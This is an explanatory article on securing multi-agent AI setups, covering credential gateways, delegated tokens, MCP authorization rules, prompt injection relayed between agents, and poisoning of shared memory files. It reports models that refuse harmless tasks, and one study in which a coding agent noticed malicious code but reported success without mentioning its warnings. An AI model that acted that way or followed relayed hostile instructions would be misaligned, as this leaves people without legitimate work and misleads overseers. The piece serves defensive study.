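A credential gateway stores credentials away from agents and adds them to approved requests. On the three-agent laptop, the developer could move the registry token from the home folder to a gateway. The agents would no longer find the token in a file, but the publishing agent could still make releases because the gateway would add the token to each upload before forwarding it to the registry.

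### How a gateway handles one request

OneCLI is an open-source gateway for web requests. According to OneCLI's project page, the developer stores the real token in the gateway and gives the agent a placeholder such as `FAKE_KEY`. OneCLI's *How the Gateway Works* describes what happens next. If the publishing agent uploads version 2.4, the request goes through five steps:

1. The agent runs its usual upload command. The command sends the request to the gateway instead of the registry, along with an access token that OneCLI issued to this agent.
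2. The gateway identifies the agent by its access token.
3. The gateway checks the developer's rules, which can depend on the agent, the host, the path and the type of request. If a rule blocks the upload, the agent gets an error and the registry token stays encrypted.
4. If the rules allow the upload, the gateway decrypts the registry token and adds it to the request.
5. The gateway sends the request to the registry and returns the response to the agent unchanged.

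Most web traffic is encrypted, so the gateway has to decrypt it before it can add a credential. OneCLI makes the agent's programs trust its own certificate, then decrypts their traffic and encrypts it again for the service. It can therefore read everything the agent sends through it, which makes the gateway worth attacking.

A gateway that returns responses unchanged can also leak secrets. Some services have a function that creates a new key and returns it, so the agent would receive that key. The developer needs a rule that blocks such functions.

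Identifying the agent is the weakest step on a shared login. The access token is a bearer token, so any program that has it can use it. OneCLI passes its proxy settings to a local agent through environment variables, which other programs under the same login can often read. The testing agent could probably copy the publishing agent's access token and make a release in its name. OneCLI's dashboard, where the developer manages secrets and rules, runs without a login by default, so an agent that can open local web pages might change the rules. Turning on OneCLI's Google sign-in should prevent that.

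fnox's *Credential proxy*, the documentation for a similar tool, warns that the proxy doesn't stop other access by the same user. Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools* describes a safer arrangement, in which the agent works inside a sandbox and the credentials stay on the host computer outside it.

### OneCLI, Tuskira's gateway and Wirken

These three open-source gateways handle different traffic. OneCLI handles web requests from any program that uses its proxy. AI Agent Gateway, from the security company Tuskira, handles calls to MCP tools and can also handle requests to model providers. Like OpenClaw, Wirken connects chat apps to agents that it runs itself.

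| Gateway | What it hides from the agent | How it identifies the agent | What can still get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneCLI | Keys for web services | An access token for each agent | Anything sent around the proxy, or to a service the rules allow |
| Tuskira's AI Agent Gateway | Credentials for MCP tools | A gateway key and a profile name | Anything sent outside the gateway, or through an allowed tool |
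| Wirken | Credentials for chat channels and MCP tools | It starts each agent itself and gives it a signing key | Traffic from MCP servers and to model providers |

Tuskira's gateway shortens the list of tools an agent sees and also checks permissions when the agent calls one. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that an agent tricked into calling a tool outside its list is still refused. But if a gateway key has no profile attached, the caller can choose one, so anyone who steals the key can ask for the most powerful profile. Developers should attach a profile to every key. The demonstration setup also stores prompts and model responses, up to 1 MiB each, until someone turns this off, so passwords that agents have read would accumulate in the gateway's own database.

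Wirken controls more of what an agent does. It keeps MCP credentials in a separate process and runs shell commands in a container with no network access by default. If the container isn't available, Wirken refuses to run the command. When an agent starts a sub-agent, Wirken enforces the operator's limits on the sub-agent's tools, permission level, number of rounds and running time. The model can't raise those limits, and chains of sub-agents can be at most four deep.

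Wirken's documentation describes the remaining gaps. MCP servers and the program that contacts the model provider open their own network connections, which Wirken doesn't restrict. Agents also share the gateway's memory space, according to Pogorelec's *Wirken* (2026). A hijacked model can't read that memory just by producing text, but a bug in the code that runs the agent might expose it. In a shared chat channel, one person's approval of certain actions covers everyone there for 30 days.

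### An agent can misuse a key it never sees

Hiding a key from an agent does not stop the agent from misusing it. In *What a Credential Vault Can and Can't Do for AI Agent Security*, OneCLI's Jonathan Fishner sums up this limit of his own product as "credential theft, not credential misuse". In his example, an agent with access to the payment service Stripe mistakenly decides to charge a customer, OneCLI adds the real key, and the charge goes through.

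A hijacked publishing agent on the laptop could likewise upload a malicious release, because the gateway would allow an approved type of request from an approved agent to an approved address.

The gateway still makes the attack harder to sustain. A thief with a copy of the registry token can publish from any computer until someone revokes it, even after the developer has cleaned the laptop. An attacker who has to go through the gateway loses access when the developer stops the agent or cancels its access token, and the gateway logs every request. The developer can also block deletions and limit releases to one a day, though the limit won't help much if that one release is malicious, since it could reach everyone who installs the software.

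Fishner also warns that agents may bypass the proxy. A program that ignores the proxy settings connects to the registry with only the placeholder, so the registry rejects its upload. The greater danger is that an agent sends the project's files to an attacker's server. This requires no credential and doesn't appear in OneCLI's log, and the developer needs firewall or container rules to prevent it. A gateway also doesn't stop an agent from deleting local files.

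### How a token can carry its own limits

Gateway rules work well for a few agents with fixed jobs. If a lead agent starts new agents throughout the day, the developer won't write a separate rule for each small task. A delegated token solves this by carrying its own limits. A good design combines attenuation (holders can narrow the token's permissions but not widen them), a short lifetime, binding to one holder, revocation, and a record of who delegated what.

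Macaroons, a token design from 2014, show how attenuation can work. They use HMAC, a function that turns a key and some text into a short tag that nobody can compute without the key. The issuer has a secret key K and creates a token with an identifier n and the tag

t₀ = HMAC(K, n).

Suppose the holder wants to pass on the token for use with only one package. The holder writes that restriction as c₁ and uses the old tag as the key for a new one:

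t₁ = HMAC(t₀, c₁).

The recipient gets n, c₁ and t₁, but not t₀. It can add another restriction in the same way, but it can't remove c₁, because that would require computing t₀ from t₁. When someone presents the token, the issuer recomputes the tags from K and checks that the request meets every restriction. Agents can therefore narrow their tokens without contacting the issuer.

OAuth token exchange uses a central authorization server instead. An agent sends its token to the server and requests a new one for the next agent. The server can give the new token fewer permissions and an earlier expiry, and record in it which agent is acting for which user. The standard allows this narrowing but does not require it. This method fails if the server is down, but requests can be refused and logged in one place.

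A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token is useful. An attacker who copies a ten-minute token at a random moment has, on average, five minutes left to use it.

Binding a token to one holder makes a copied token useless on its own. The holder uses a private key to prove its identity, and the service checks the proof against the key named in the token. Two OAuth standards do this. Mutual TLS proves identity when the connection opens, and DPoP adds a signature to each request. Neither helps if the thief also gets the private key, as in the OpenClaw theft that Hudson Rock documented.

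Revoking a token means cancelling it before it expires, and this should also cancel every token derived from it. A service that checks only the signature and expiry time will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires, so the service also has to check an up-to-date revocation list or query the issuer.

### One release, from the user to the release agent

Suppose the developer maintains a package called paintbox, along with several others, and has these permissions:

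U = {read code, change code, run tests, publish any package, delete releases}

The developer asks a lead agent to prepare a new version of paintbox by the evening, and gives it a token with fewer permissions:

L = {read code, change code, run tests, publish paintbox}

When the tests pass, the lead agent starts a release agent and gives it ten minutes to do one thing:

R = {publish paintbox 2.4}

The sets of allowed actions are nested, with R ⊆ L ⊆ U. If hostile text leads the release agent to try to delete old releases, the request fails because deletion isn't in R. If the agent asks for a broader token, it can get only the requested permissions that are in R. The record for the release agent's token would list the developer, the lead agent and the release agent in that order, with the permissions and expiry time at each step.

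With attenuation, the lead agent's token L has to include every permission its sub-agents will need. This makes the lead agent a better target than any of them, especially if it also reads bug reports from strangers. The developer could avoid this by giving the release agent its token directly and leaving permission to publish out of L, but the lead agent then couldn't make a release on its own.

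R still allows one harmful action, which is publishing the wrong files as version 2.4. The developer could narrow R further by specifying the finished build's cryptographic fingerprint, so that a hijacked release agent couldn't swap in another file. This works only if the build is clean. If a hijacked coding agent put hostile code into the project before the build, the fingerprint would match the hostile build.

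A public registry may not accept tokens this narrow. A gateway could check the narrow token and then use the broader registry token on the agent's behalf, so the two defences work well together.

The record is useful only if the agents can't rewrite it. Wirken protects its log with a hash chain and signs the latest fingerprint after every turn. Each entry depends on a fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. But an attacker under the same login could rewrite both the log and the key used to check it, so the developer has to keep a copy of that key on another machine. Even a perfect record would show a hijacked release as properly delegated. The record helps an investigator but doesn't prevent the release.

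### What MCP's July 2026 rules cover

MCP's latest authorization rules took effect on 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits, so the rules matter to many developers.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional and sets rules for servers that an agent reaches over HTTP. Local servers that use stdio should get their credentials from their environment instead, so the rules do little for a typical server on a developer's laptop.

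When a harness first contacts a protected remote server without a token, the server rejects the request and can list the permissions, called scopes, that the request needs. The harness finds the authorization server and opens a browser for the user to approve access. It then receives a token issued for that MCP server only. The MCP server must reject tokens issued for any other server, and it must not pass the token it receives on to another service. To contact GitHub, for example, it must get a separate token. A hostile MCP server therefore can't use the tokens it receives at other servers that follow these rules.

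These limits control where a token works, but it is still a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it there. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says that requests with a stolen token look legitimate, and recommends short-lived tokens to limit the damage.

An agent's permissions can also grow during a long task, which is the opposite of attenuation. If a harness has permission to read files and the server requires permission to write them, the harness should request a new token with both permissions so that it doesn't lose the read access it still needs.

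Most of the July changes make existing checks stricter. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a harness must check the issuer's name when an authorization response includes it, and must not reuse its client credentials with a different authorization server. The issuer check stops a hostile authorization server from tricking the harness into sending it a code that an honest server issued. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) counts six such refinements and says none is a fundamentally new concept.

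The rules also use "confused deputy" more narrowly than security researchers usually do. SlashID's *Breaking MCP at the Identity Layer* explains the attack they cover. An MCP server connects many harnesses to an outside service but uses the same client ID for all of them. A user approves access once, and the outside service records the approval in a browser cookie. An attacker then registers a client with the MCP server and sends the user a link. When the user opens it, the outside service recognises the ID and skips the approval screen, and the attacker receives a code that gives access to the user's account. The rules now require such a server to get the user's consent for each newly registered client. This prevents the attack, but hostile text can still misdirect an agent that already has permission.

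Companies can also use a Model Context Protocol extension that lets users get access through their employer's sign-in system, without approving each server. SlashID found that the access token can outlast the approval that produces it. In the specification's example, the approval lasts 300 seconds and the token lasts 24 hours. If the company cancels the employee's access a few minutes later, the token may keep working until the next day. The approval also covers only one step, so it doesn't limit or record what happens when one agent passes work to another. SlashID sells tools for detecting these problems, but anyone can check its reading against the specification.

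Many servers don't follow the basic rules. *Delegation Without Trust* reports that Zhou and colleagues examined 7,973 live remote MCP servers and found that more than 40% offered tools without any authentication. They also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

### Four threats and eight requirements

The authors of that paper, Panduranga Sai Varma Dantuluri and Jyotirmoy Sundi, published it on 31 August 2026 to test whether current tools can contain an agent that an attacker fully controls. They consider four threats:

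- a confused deputy misdirected by hostile text;
- the theft and reuse of a token;
- hostile text that gets an agent to use permissions beyond its task;
- a compromised sub-agent with more permissions than its task needs.

From these, they derive eight requirements. The table shows them in plain language, with the paper's ratings for MCP.

| Requirement | What it means | MCP's rules |
|---|---|---|
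| Provenance | Every permission traces back to a person's grant | Partial |
| Attenuation | Delegation can only narrow permissions | No |
| Binding | A token works only for its intended holder | Partial |
| Short life | Tokens expire quickly | Yes |
| Rotation | Keys and secrets change automatically | Partial or no |
| Revocation | Cancellations take effect promptly | Partial or no |
| Audit | A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to its delegation | Partial or no |
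| Outside enforcement | Software outside the model makes the decision | Partial |

The ratings for rotation, revocation and audit are uncertain because the paper rates MCP twice and the results differ. The "yes" for short life also looks generous, since MCP only recommends short-lived tokens and the extension's example token lasts a day.

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, the Microsoft library from which AG2 split off, met none of the eight requirements by default. The paper rates all three as vulnerable to all four threats. MCP did slightly better because each of its tokens works at only one server, which partially protects against token theft. None of the three libraries claims to be an authorization system, so the result mainly means developers have to add one.

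The researchers ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of the model. They assessed CrewAI and AutoGen from their code, and MCP from its specification. These methods seem adequate for finding out whether a check exists, but they don't measure how often a real model would trigger the problem.

### What the broker's results are worth

Dantuluri and Sundi also built an authorization broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and their tools. It gives each agent a token that has narrower permissions than its parent's, expires soon and is tied to the agent's identity. It checks every tool call against the token without calling a model, and logs the chain of delegation.

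The researchers compared the broker with a basic system of their own, which passed one powerful token to every agent and left all decisions to the agents. All four threats succeeded against the basic system and none against the broker. The broker also resisted 11 attacks on its design, such as removing a restriction or using a token whose parent had been revoked, and it rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. The 11 attacks are better evidence than the forgeries, because random forgeries have practically no chance against a sound HMAC signature. Rejecting them mostly confirms that the broker checks the signature at all.

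In another test, the attacker succeeded by presenting the victim's identity along with the stolen token. The researchers expected this, because the broker relies on a separate system to prove who each agent is. Relying on it would be a serious weakness on a laptop where every agent can read the others' keys.

In 2,000 randomly generated scenarios in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 with the powerful token, but a mean of only 1.5 with the broker. The gap is largely a result of the setup, because the researchers gave the sub-agents tasks that needed 1.5 actions on average and the broker allowed exactly those actions. They acknowledge this and put more weight on their finding that adding tools to the environment doesn't increase what a compromised sub-agent can do. That is a real advantage, although a permission to run shell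 commands would undo much of it, as with the capability registry.

Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and issuing a narrower token took about 5.4. For a task with 300 tool calls, the checks would take less than a thousandth of a second in total. A broker on another machine would add network delays, but these would usually be short compared with the time a model takes to respond. Setting up the broker and keeping it running is a bigger burden than these delays.

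Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a related product called LLM Shield. They haven't released the broker's code, connected the broker to the libraries they studied or tested it with a live model. The design is sensible and uses well-known methods, so the results are plausible, but they don't show how well the broker would work in real software projects.

### Can a broker stop a confused deputy?

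The claim that the broker blocks confused deputies holds only when the attacker wants something outside the agent's narrowed permissions. In the paper's definition of the threat, "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The broker can check whether an action is authorized, but not whether anyone intended it.

Whether a token that narrows permission is enough depends on the kind of confused deputy. An employee without access to the salary database can't get salary figures through an agent that has to use a token derived from the employee's own permissions. Hardy's capabilities give the same protection.

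The testing agent's message to the publishing agent is harder to handle. If the broker allows only actions that both agents have permission for, a hijacked testing agent can't trigger a release, but neither can an uncompromised one, so the handover the developer wanted no longer works. The developer must either give the testing agent permission to request releases or approve each release personally.

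Narrowing permissions doesn't help when the harmful action is part of the task. The release agent must be able to publish version 2.4. If it receives a false message that the tests have passed, it can publish a broken or malicious version with a valid token, and the broker will approve the request. Dantuluri and Sundi's more modest claim, that a hijacked agent can't exceed the permissions it received, holds up much better.

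Some newer systems try to check actions more closely against what the user meant. The paper describes PAuth, which uses the user's request to work out what values each action should involve, so a service can reject a value that came from injected text. Others track where data came from and restrict what it can influence. Both kinds of system could catch some misuse that a permission check misses, and developers could use them alongside a broker.

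### Standards for agent identity

Most of the methods a broker needs already exist as separate standards. Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine of them and found that none met all eight requirements. They also found no standard way to combine attenuation, binding, short lifetimes and external enforcement each time one agent delegates to another.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is working on parts of this. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) proposes applying OAuth and WIMSE, an existing framework for identifying running programs, instead of inventing new protocols. Its authors come from six companies, including OpenAI, AWS and Okta. The IETF's WIMSE working group has since adopted the proposal and replaced it with its own draft. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the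 subject, and the final text may be quite different.

A separate draft, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), deals more directly with chains of agents. It combines several OAuth extensions to cover evidence of the user's consent and delegation over multiple steps, which could fill the gap SlashID found in MCP. The July version expires in January 2027, and as an individual submission it has less standing than a working group's draft.

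In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) says the agency is considering a demonstration project and asks what the project should cover. *NIST NCCoE Just Asked the Multi-Hop Delegation Question* lists the standards NIST named as a starting point, including MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE, a system that gives running programs identities they can prove. NIST (2026) also asked how to log agents' actions so that nobody can later deny them, and how to limit prompt injection. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference session on the feedback and NIST's next steps.

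## Messages and shared memory as routes of attack

An attacker can reach the publishing agent without ever getting text in front of it. Suppose a stranger files a bug report and hides a request in an HTML comment, which a web page doesn't display but an agent reading the raw text will see. The request asks for a particular change to go out in a quick release. It could travel across the laptop like this:

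1. The coding agent reads the report in order to fix the bug. It can't publish anything, because the developer has moved the registry token behind a gateway.
2. The coding agent summarises the report for the others. The summary includes the request, now worded as an ordinary part of the job.
3. The connecting tool delivers the summary to the publishing agent under the name "coder".
4. The publishing agent, which has never seen the bug report, reads a plausible request from a colleague. It has permission to publish, so it does.

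By the last step, the clues that might have exposed the request, including the hidden comment and the unknown author, have disappeared. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same loss of context in tool calls. When one agent prepares a call and another runs it, the second agent lacks information the first one had, including the results of any security checks.

### A genuine sender can pass on a hostile message

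A cryptographic signature on the summary would prove that it came from the coding agent and that nobody had altered it. This would be useful in a tool like agmsg, which doesn't check senders' names. But the signature wouldn't show that the stranger had suggested the release, and the safety of a message depends on where its content came from.

Trust between agents can make these attacks worse. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) warns that OpenClaw agents may trust one another based on cached approvals and past interactions. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured how trust forms by having models play repeated games with a partner whose work they could check. When the partner was always reliable, Claude Opus went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 from 2.8 to 0.4. Two smaller models changed much less. Checking a reliable partner less often saves effort, but it also means less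 checking of an attacker who takes over that partner. One early failure by the partner kept the models checking more in later games.

### When some agents are hostile from the start

Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, studied systems where an attacker already controls some agents, perhaps because an untrusted company supplied them. A manager agent splits a task into parts, gives each part to a group of ten agents with the same job, and combines their answers. The researchers used four groups and made two agents in one of them hostile. The agents ran on AutoGen and CrewAI with a mix of six models, three of them versions of GPT-5.6.

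The hostile agents test and refine their answers before submitting them. One model drafts false answers, a copy of the manager combines them with honest ones, and another model scores the result and suggests improvements. The best drafts go through up to 15 rounds of refinement. When the attacker knew the honest agents' answers, the manager's model and its method of combining answers, the attack succeeded in up to 100% of tasks. An attacker who knew none of these could still make a manager that summarised the answers get 61% of news tasks wrong and give the attacker's chosen answer in 49%.

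The researchers' defence, SecMAS, has the manager pick one answer instead of blending them all. It turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the similarity of every pair. In a group of *m* agents with at most *f* hostile ones, an answer's score is the sum of its similarities to the *m* − *f* − 2 answers most like it:

S(*r*) = Σ cos(*e*ᵣ, *e*ₛ), summed over those nearest answers *s*.

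With ten agents, two of them hostile, each answer needs six close neighbours. The hostile agents can give identical answers, but each still needs five honest answers close to its own. SecMAS cut the attacks' success rate to nearly zero, even when they were designed to beat it, and the systems did about as well as before on ordinary tasks.

The paper's mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results. If every honest answer has a similarity of at least 0.99 to the correct one, the bound for this group size guarantees a similarity of only about 0.90 for the answer that SecMAS picks. Two instructions could easily be that similar and still name different versions of a package.

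SecMAS also needs at least four agents doing the same job to tolerate one hostile agent, and it uses several times as many model calls as a single agent would. The three agents on the laptop do different jobs, so they produce no duplicate answers to compare. If all ten agents in a group read the same hostile web page, there may be no honest majority left.

### Honest agents that pass on an attack

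Most attackers control a file or a web page and have no agent of their own. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested what such an attacker could do to AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. The hostile text imitated an error message saying that a file had to be run before it could be read. The agent that opened the file reported the error, the coordinating agent treated the report as genuine, and a third agent ran the file.

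On average, hostile web pages worked in 45% to 64% of attempts, depending on the system, though the paper's separate figures for each model suggest that most of these averages should be somewhat higher. With some combinations of system and model, the pages worked every time. Ordinary prompt injections worked at most 1% of the time. GPT-4o never ran malicious code when the researchers asked for it directly, but the false error messages worked against it in 58% to 90% of attempts.

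Triedman and colleagues describe this as a confused deputy problem, because the coordinator trusts each agent to report honestly on its own work. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the coordinator without mentioning them. The coordinator then ordered the agent to run the code.

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, compared the same attack by three routes on 18 models. They counted a model as vulnerable if it installed malware in at least one trial:

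| Where the model met the instruction | Vulnerable models |
|---|---|
| In a direct prompt | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| In a poisoned document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| In a request from another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models did not run the commands in a poisoned document, but they ran the same commands when another agent passed them on. The receiving agent treated the commands as normal work, so no persuasion was needed.

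The 100% figure is the share of models that gave in at least once, not the share of attempts that succeeded. Each model faced six prompts, each run up to three times. A model that gave in to 10% of attempts would have an 85% chance of doing so at least once in 18 independent runs. In addition, the receiving agent's only job was to carry out the other agent's instructions, and its prompt said little about security. The experiment shows that a model's resistance can disappear when a request comes from another agent, but not how often this would happen in a more careful setup.

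### Newer models, and attackers who try again

Both of those studies used models from 2025 or earlier. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks on each of five models in systems where a coordinating agent gives work to two to four specialist agents. Without added defences, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. They also succeeded only 2.1% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the weakest model, perhaps because it completed only 28% of ordinary tasks.

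Recent models also resist most attacks that people have tried. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected 43 hidden instructions from GitHub and tested each one once on each of five models, using simulated tools. Four models never obeyed the instructions. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, followed four of the eight that forged a verdict and four of the 19 meant to steal secrets.

Such low rates apply to a fixed list of attacks, but a real attacker can revise the text and try again. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested this on agents that use a web browser. The original injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks. With up to 64 attempts per task, success rose to 30.7% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2% against GPT-5.5 (the model that resisted all 949 attacks on the fixed list) and at least 78.8% against the other five models.

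Many of the successful attacks only altered the agent's answer. Attacks that had to change something in an application succeeded 7.9% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 28.5% against GPT-5.5. This is reassuring for an agent working alone but less so for connected agents, where one agent's altered answer becomes the next agent's input.

Later agents in a pipeline don't reliably catch attacks. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026), prompt injection succeeded 61% to 72% of the time across three models, and the pipelines recovered in at most 22% of cases under any type of attack. The type of attack affected the success rate about four times as much as the choice of model.

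The testing agent may be the easiest for an attacker to compromise. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) put hostile instructions in code repositories and gave coding agents various jobs. With every combination of harness and model, the attacks succeeded most often, and the agents warned about them least often, when the job was to run the tests.

Attacks don't always spread between agents. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes group chats in which one agent revealed a secret but the other two didn't repeat it. In a second system, where a lead agent coordinated sub-agents, sending a prompt once failed in all five trials, but repeating it up to 15 times worked in three of five. These samples are tiny, but they again suggest that persistence helps the attacker.

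### Memory as a message without a sender

A note in a shared file or database also carries instructions between agents, but it often doesn't record who wrote it, what it was based on or when it stops being true. Some tools include a shared store by design. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), Hermes can coordinate a group of agents through a shared SQLite database, whereas OpenClaw sends text and tool calls between processes.

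Agents that can write to the same folder have a shared memory, even if the tool doesn't provide one. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with agents that had been given harmful goals in their prompts. When the researchers turned off the memory feature, some agents passed on the goals through shared files.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed a single hostile tool result through five open-source memory systems. Each system works in a cycle. After session *t*, it updates the old memory using the record of the session, and before the next session it retrieves the entries that seem relevant to the new request:

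M*ₜ* = U(M*ₜ*₋₁, session *t*)

context for session *t* + 1 = ρ(M*ₜ*, new request)

The update U may summarise, split or merge text, so an attack can survive in different words. In the researchers' example, an email falsely claims that the user wants copies of outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the claim as a preference could leak every later one, long after the email has dropped out of its context.

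The study separates persistence, in which the original entry stays in memory, from propagation, in which later sessions create new entries containing the attack. An agent that obeys the instruction produces a record of doing so, which the memory system may also save. Deleting the original entry would then leave the copies. All five systems were susceptible, though to different degrees, and tailoring the hostile text to the memory system raised its success by about 2% to 31%.

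### Attacks that wait

A poisoned memory can stay inactive until a suitable task triggers it. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models to save false memories from hostile documents and use them after the documents were gone. *PerMIT* (2026) describes a similar attack called Trojan Hippo, which enters through one tool call and takes effect only in a later session. A defence that examines one exchange at a time can miss these attacks, because the harmful action and the text that caused it are in different sessions.

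*AutoRedClaw* (2026) measured delayed attacks that plant text in OpenClaw's `AGENTS.md`, which holds standing instructions, or `MEMORY.md`, which holds saved notes. The table shows how often the planted text later led to the action the attacker wanted, with 30 cases for each file and model.

| Model in OpenClaw | Through `AGENTS.md` | Through `MEMORY.md` |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60.0% | 43.3% |
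| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.7% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.7% | 93.3% |

The harness also makes a large difference. With the same Sonnet 4.5 model, an attack through Claude Code's equivalent file, `CLAUDE.md`, worked in only 13.3% of cases. But Claude Code completed 36.7% of the users' tasks during these attacks, compared with 83.3% for OpenClaw, so it may have resisted more attacks partly because it did less.

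### How poison spreads between agents

The simplest way for poisoned memories to spread is through a shared store. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how hostile text saved in one agent's private memory can move into the shared store and mislead agents that had no contact with its source. *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites evidence that poisoned memories spread more readily when agents share memory than when they keep separate memories. They could also spread through a shared store like Ruflo's, or to a sub-agent that starts with a copy of its parent's memory.

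An attack can still spread between agents with separate memories if people exchange documents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of people who each had a private assistant. The assistants couldn't contact one another and only read and wrote documents for their users. In larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, one poisoned document still reached 60% to 80% of the assistants, in chains of up to eight hand-offs.

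The main version of the attack relies on a server run by the attacker. Assistants tend to shorten or reword the hostile text each time they save it, so it degrades as it spreads. The attacker therefore has each assistant send new documents to the server, which restores the full text. Blocking unknown internet addresses would stop this version, but OpenClaw, the harness in the experiment, allows agents to fetch public web pages by default.

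An attack also spreads more easily when agents exchange more documents. In the lightest workload, an assistant received an average of 1.2 documents from others. For an outbreak to keep growing, each infected assistant has to infect more than one other, so about 83% of those documents would have to pass on the attack. In the busiest workload, with 4.6 documents, 22% would be enough. These thresholds are rough because some documents go out before their author is infected and others go to the same person twice. Agents on one laptop may exchange dozens of files and messages in an hour.

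*AgentWorm* (2026) describes a more direct attack that writes itself into an agent's `AGENTS.md` file and then sends itself to other agents through shared channels. If the receiving agent hesitates, the infected agent tries again with a different justification. Some versions travel inside a web page or a skill, so the text passes from one agent to the next almost unchanged.

### Training models to resist

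Training is the easiest defence for developers because it comes with the model, and newer models' results on fixed attacks suggest that it helps. However, it also causes refusals, which block the legitimate task as well as the attack. In the test of 43 real attacks from GitHub, Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 cases and Sonnet 5.5 in 16. Some of these refusals continued after the researchers removed the hidden text. A stranger who can't make an agent leak a secret might therefore still be able to stop it from working. Sonnet responded better in 24 cases by pointing out the injection, often while completing the task.

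Models can also refuse harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 tasks that contained no attack, possibly because it recognised features of a security test.

Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* that OpenAI plans to train models to distrust instructions from other agents outside approved channels. However, the request in the bug report would arrive through an approved channel.

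Warnings in the prompt are very easy to add but less dependable. *Hidden in Memory* found that their effect varied with the model and with whether attackers adapted to the warnings.

### Labels for where text came from

In information-flow control, software outside the model labels each piece of text with its origin and keeps the label attached as agents pass the text on. When an agent combines several pieces, the result gets the label of the least trusted one. The developer can then set a rule that text from strangers may not trigger a release. A coding agent's summary of a stranger's bug report would carry the label "stranger", so the software would block any release it would trigger or ask the developer.

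The program that fetches a text has to be the one that labels where the text came from. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) demonstrates an attack on Claude Code that fakes a text's origin, which would defeat a label that the model only reads in its prompt.

The larger problem is that a model mixes everything in its context. Once the coding agent has read one bug report, anything it writes could depend on that report, so all its later messages get the lowest label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that labels can build up until they apply to everything. On the laptop, every release might soon need the developer's approval. The paper suggests letting people approve particular exceptions and letting a signed change from a known maintainer keep a more trusted label.

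The arrangement of the agents affects how much useful work these rules prevent. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that densely connected systems lost less work, and that some features of the agent network had correlations of up to 0.96 with the loss. The analysis didn't run any models, so it is better for comparing designs than for predicting how much work a real project would lose.

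More precise tracking would reduce the unnecessary blocks. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which looks for the influence of untrusted text even after a model has reworded it. In 400 test scenarios, it found 93.5% of the cases where such text had influenced an action, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct. Its combined score on these two measures was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for an earlier label-based method. However, the researchers wrote the test themselves, and NeuroTaint examines the records only after the agents have finished, so it can help investigate a release but not prevent one.

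Simpler limits can also work well. Removing HTML comments from a GitHub page before an agent reads it stops every attack hidden in the comments, according to *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, but it also removes legitimate instructions that maintainers hide there. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 routes of attack on a system of six agents, and four changes to the system's design cut the attacks' success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

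On the laptop, the developer could let the publishing agent receive only a package name and a version number. This would block the bug report's request, but also any useful warning from the testing agent. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites research that found, more generally, that defences that slow the spread of hostile instructions also make it harder for agents to work together.

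### Separating the reader from the actor

CaMeL is a defence that divides one agent's work between two models, a planner and a reader. The planner receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. The reader processes untrusted text but has no tools. The program passes the reader's results along as variables, without returning them to the planner. A hostile web page can therefore change a value in the plan but can't add a step.

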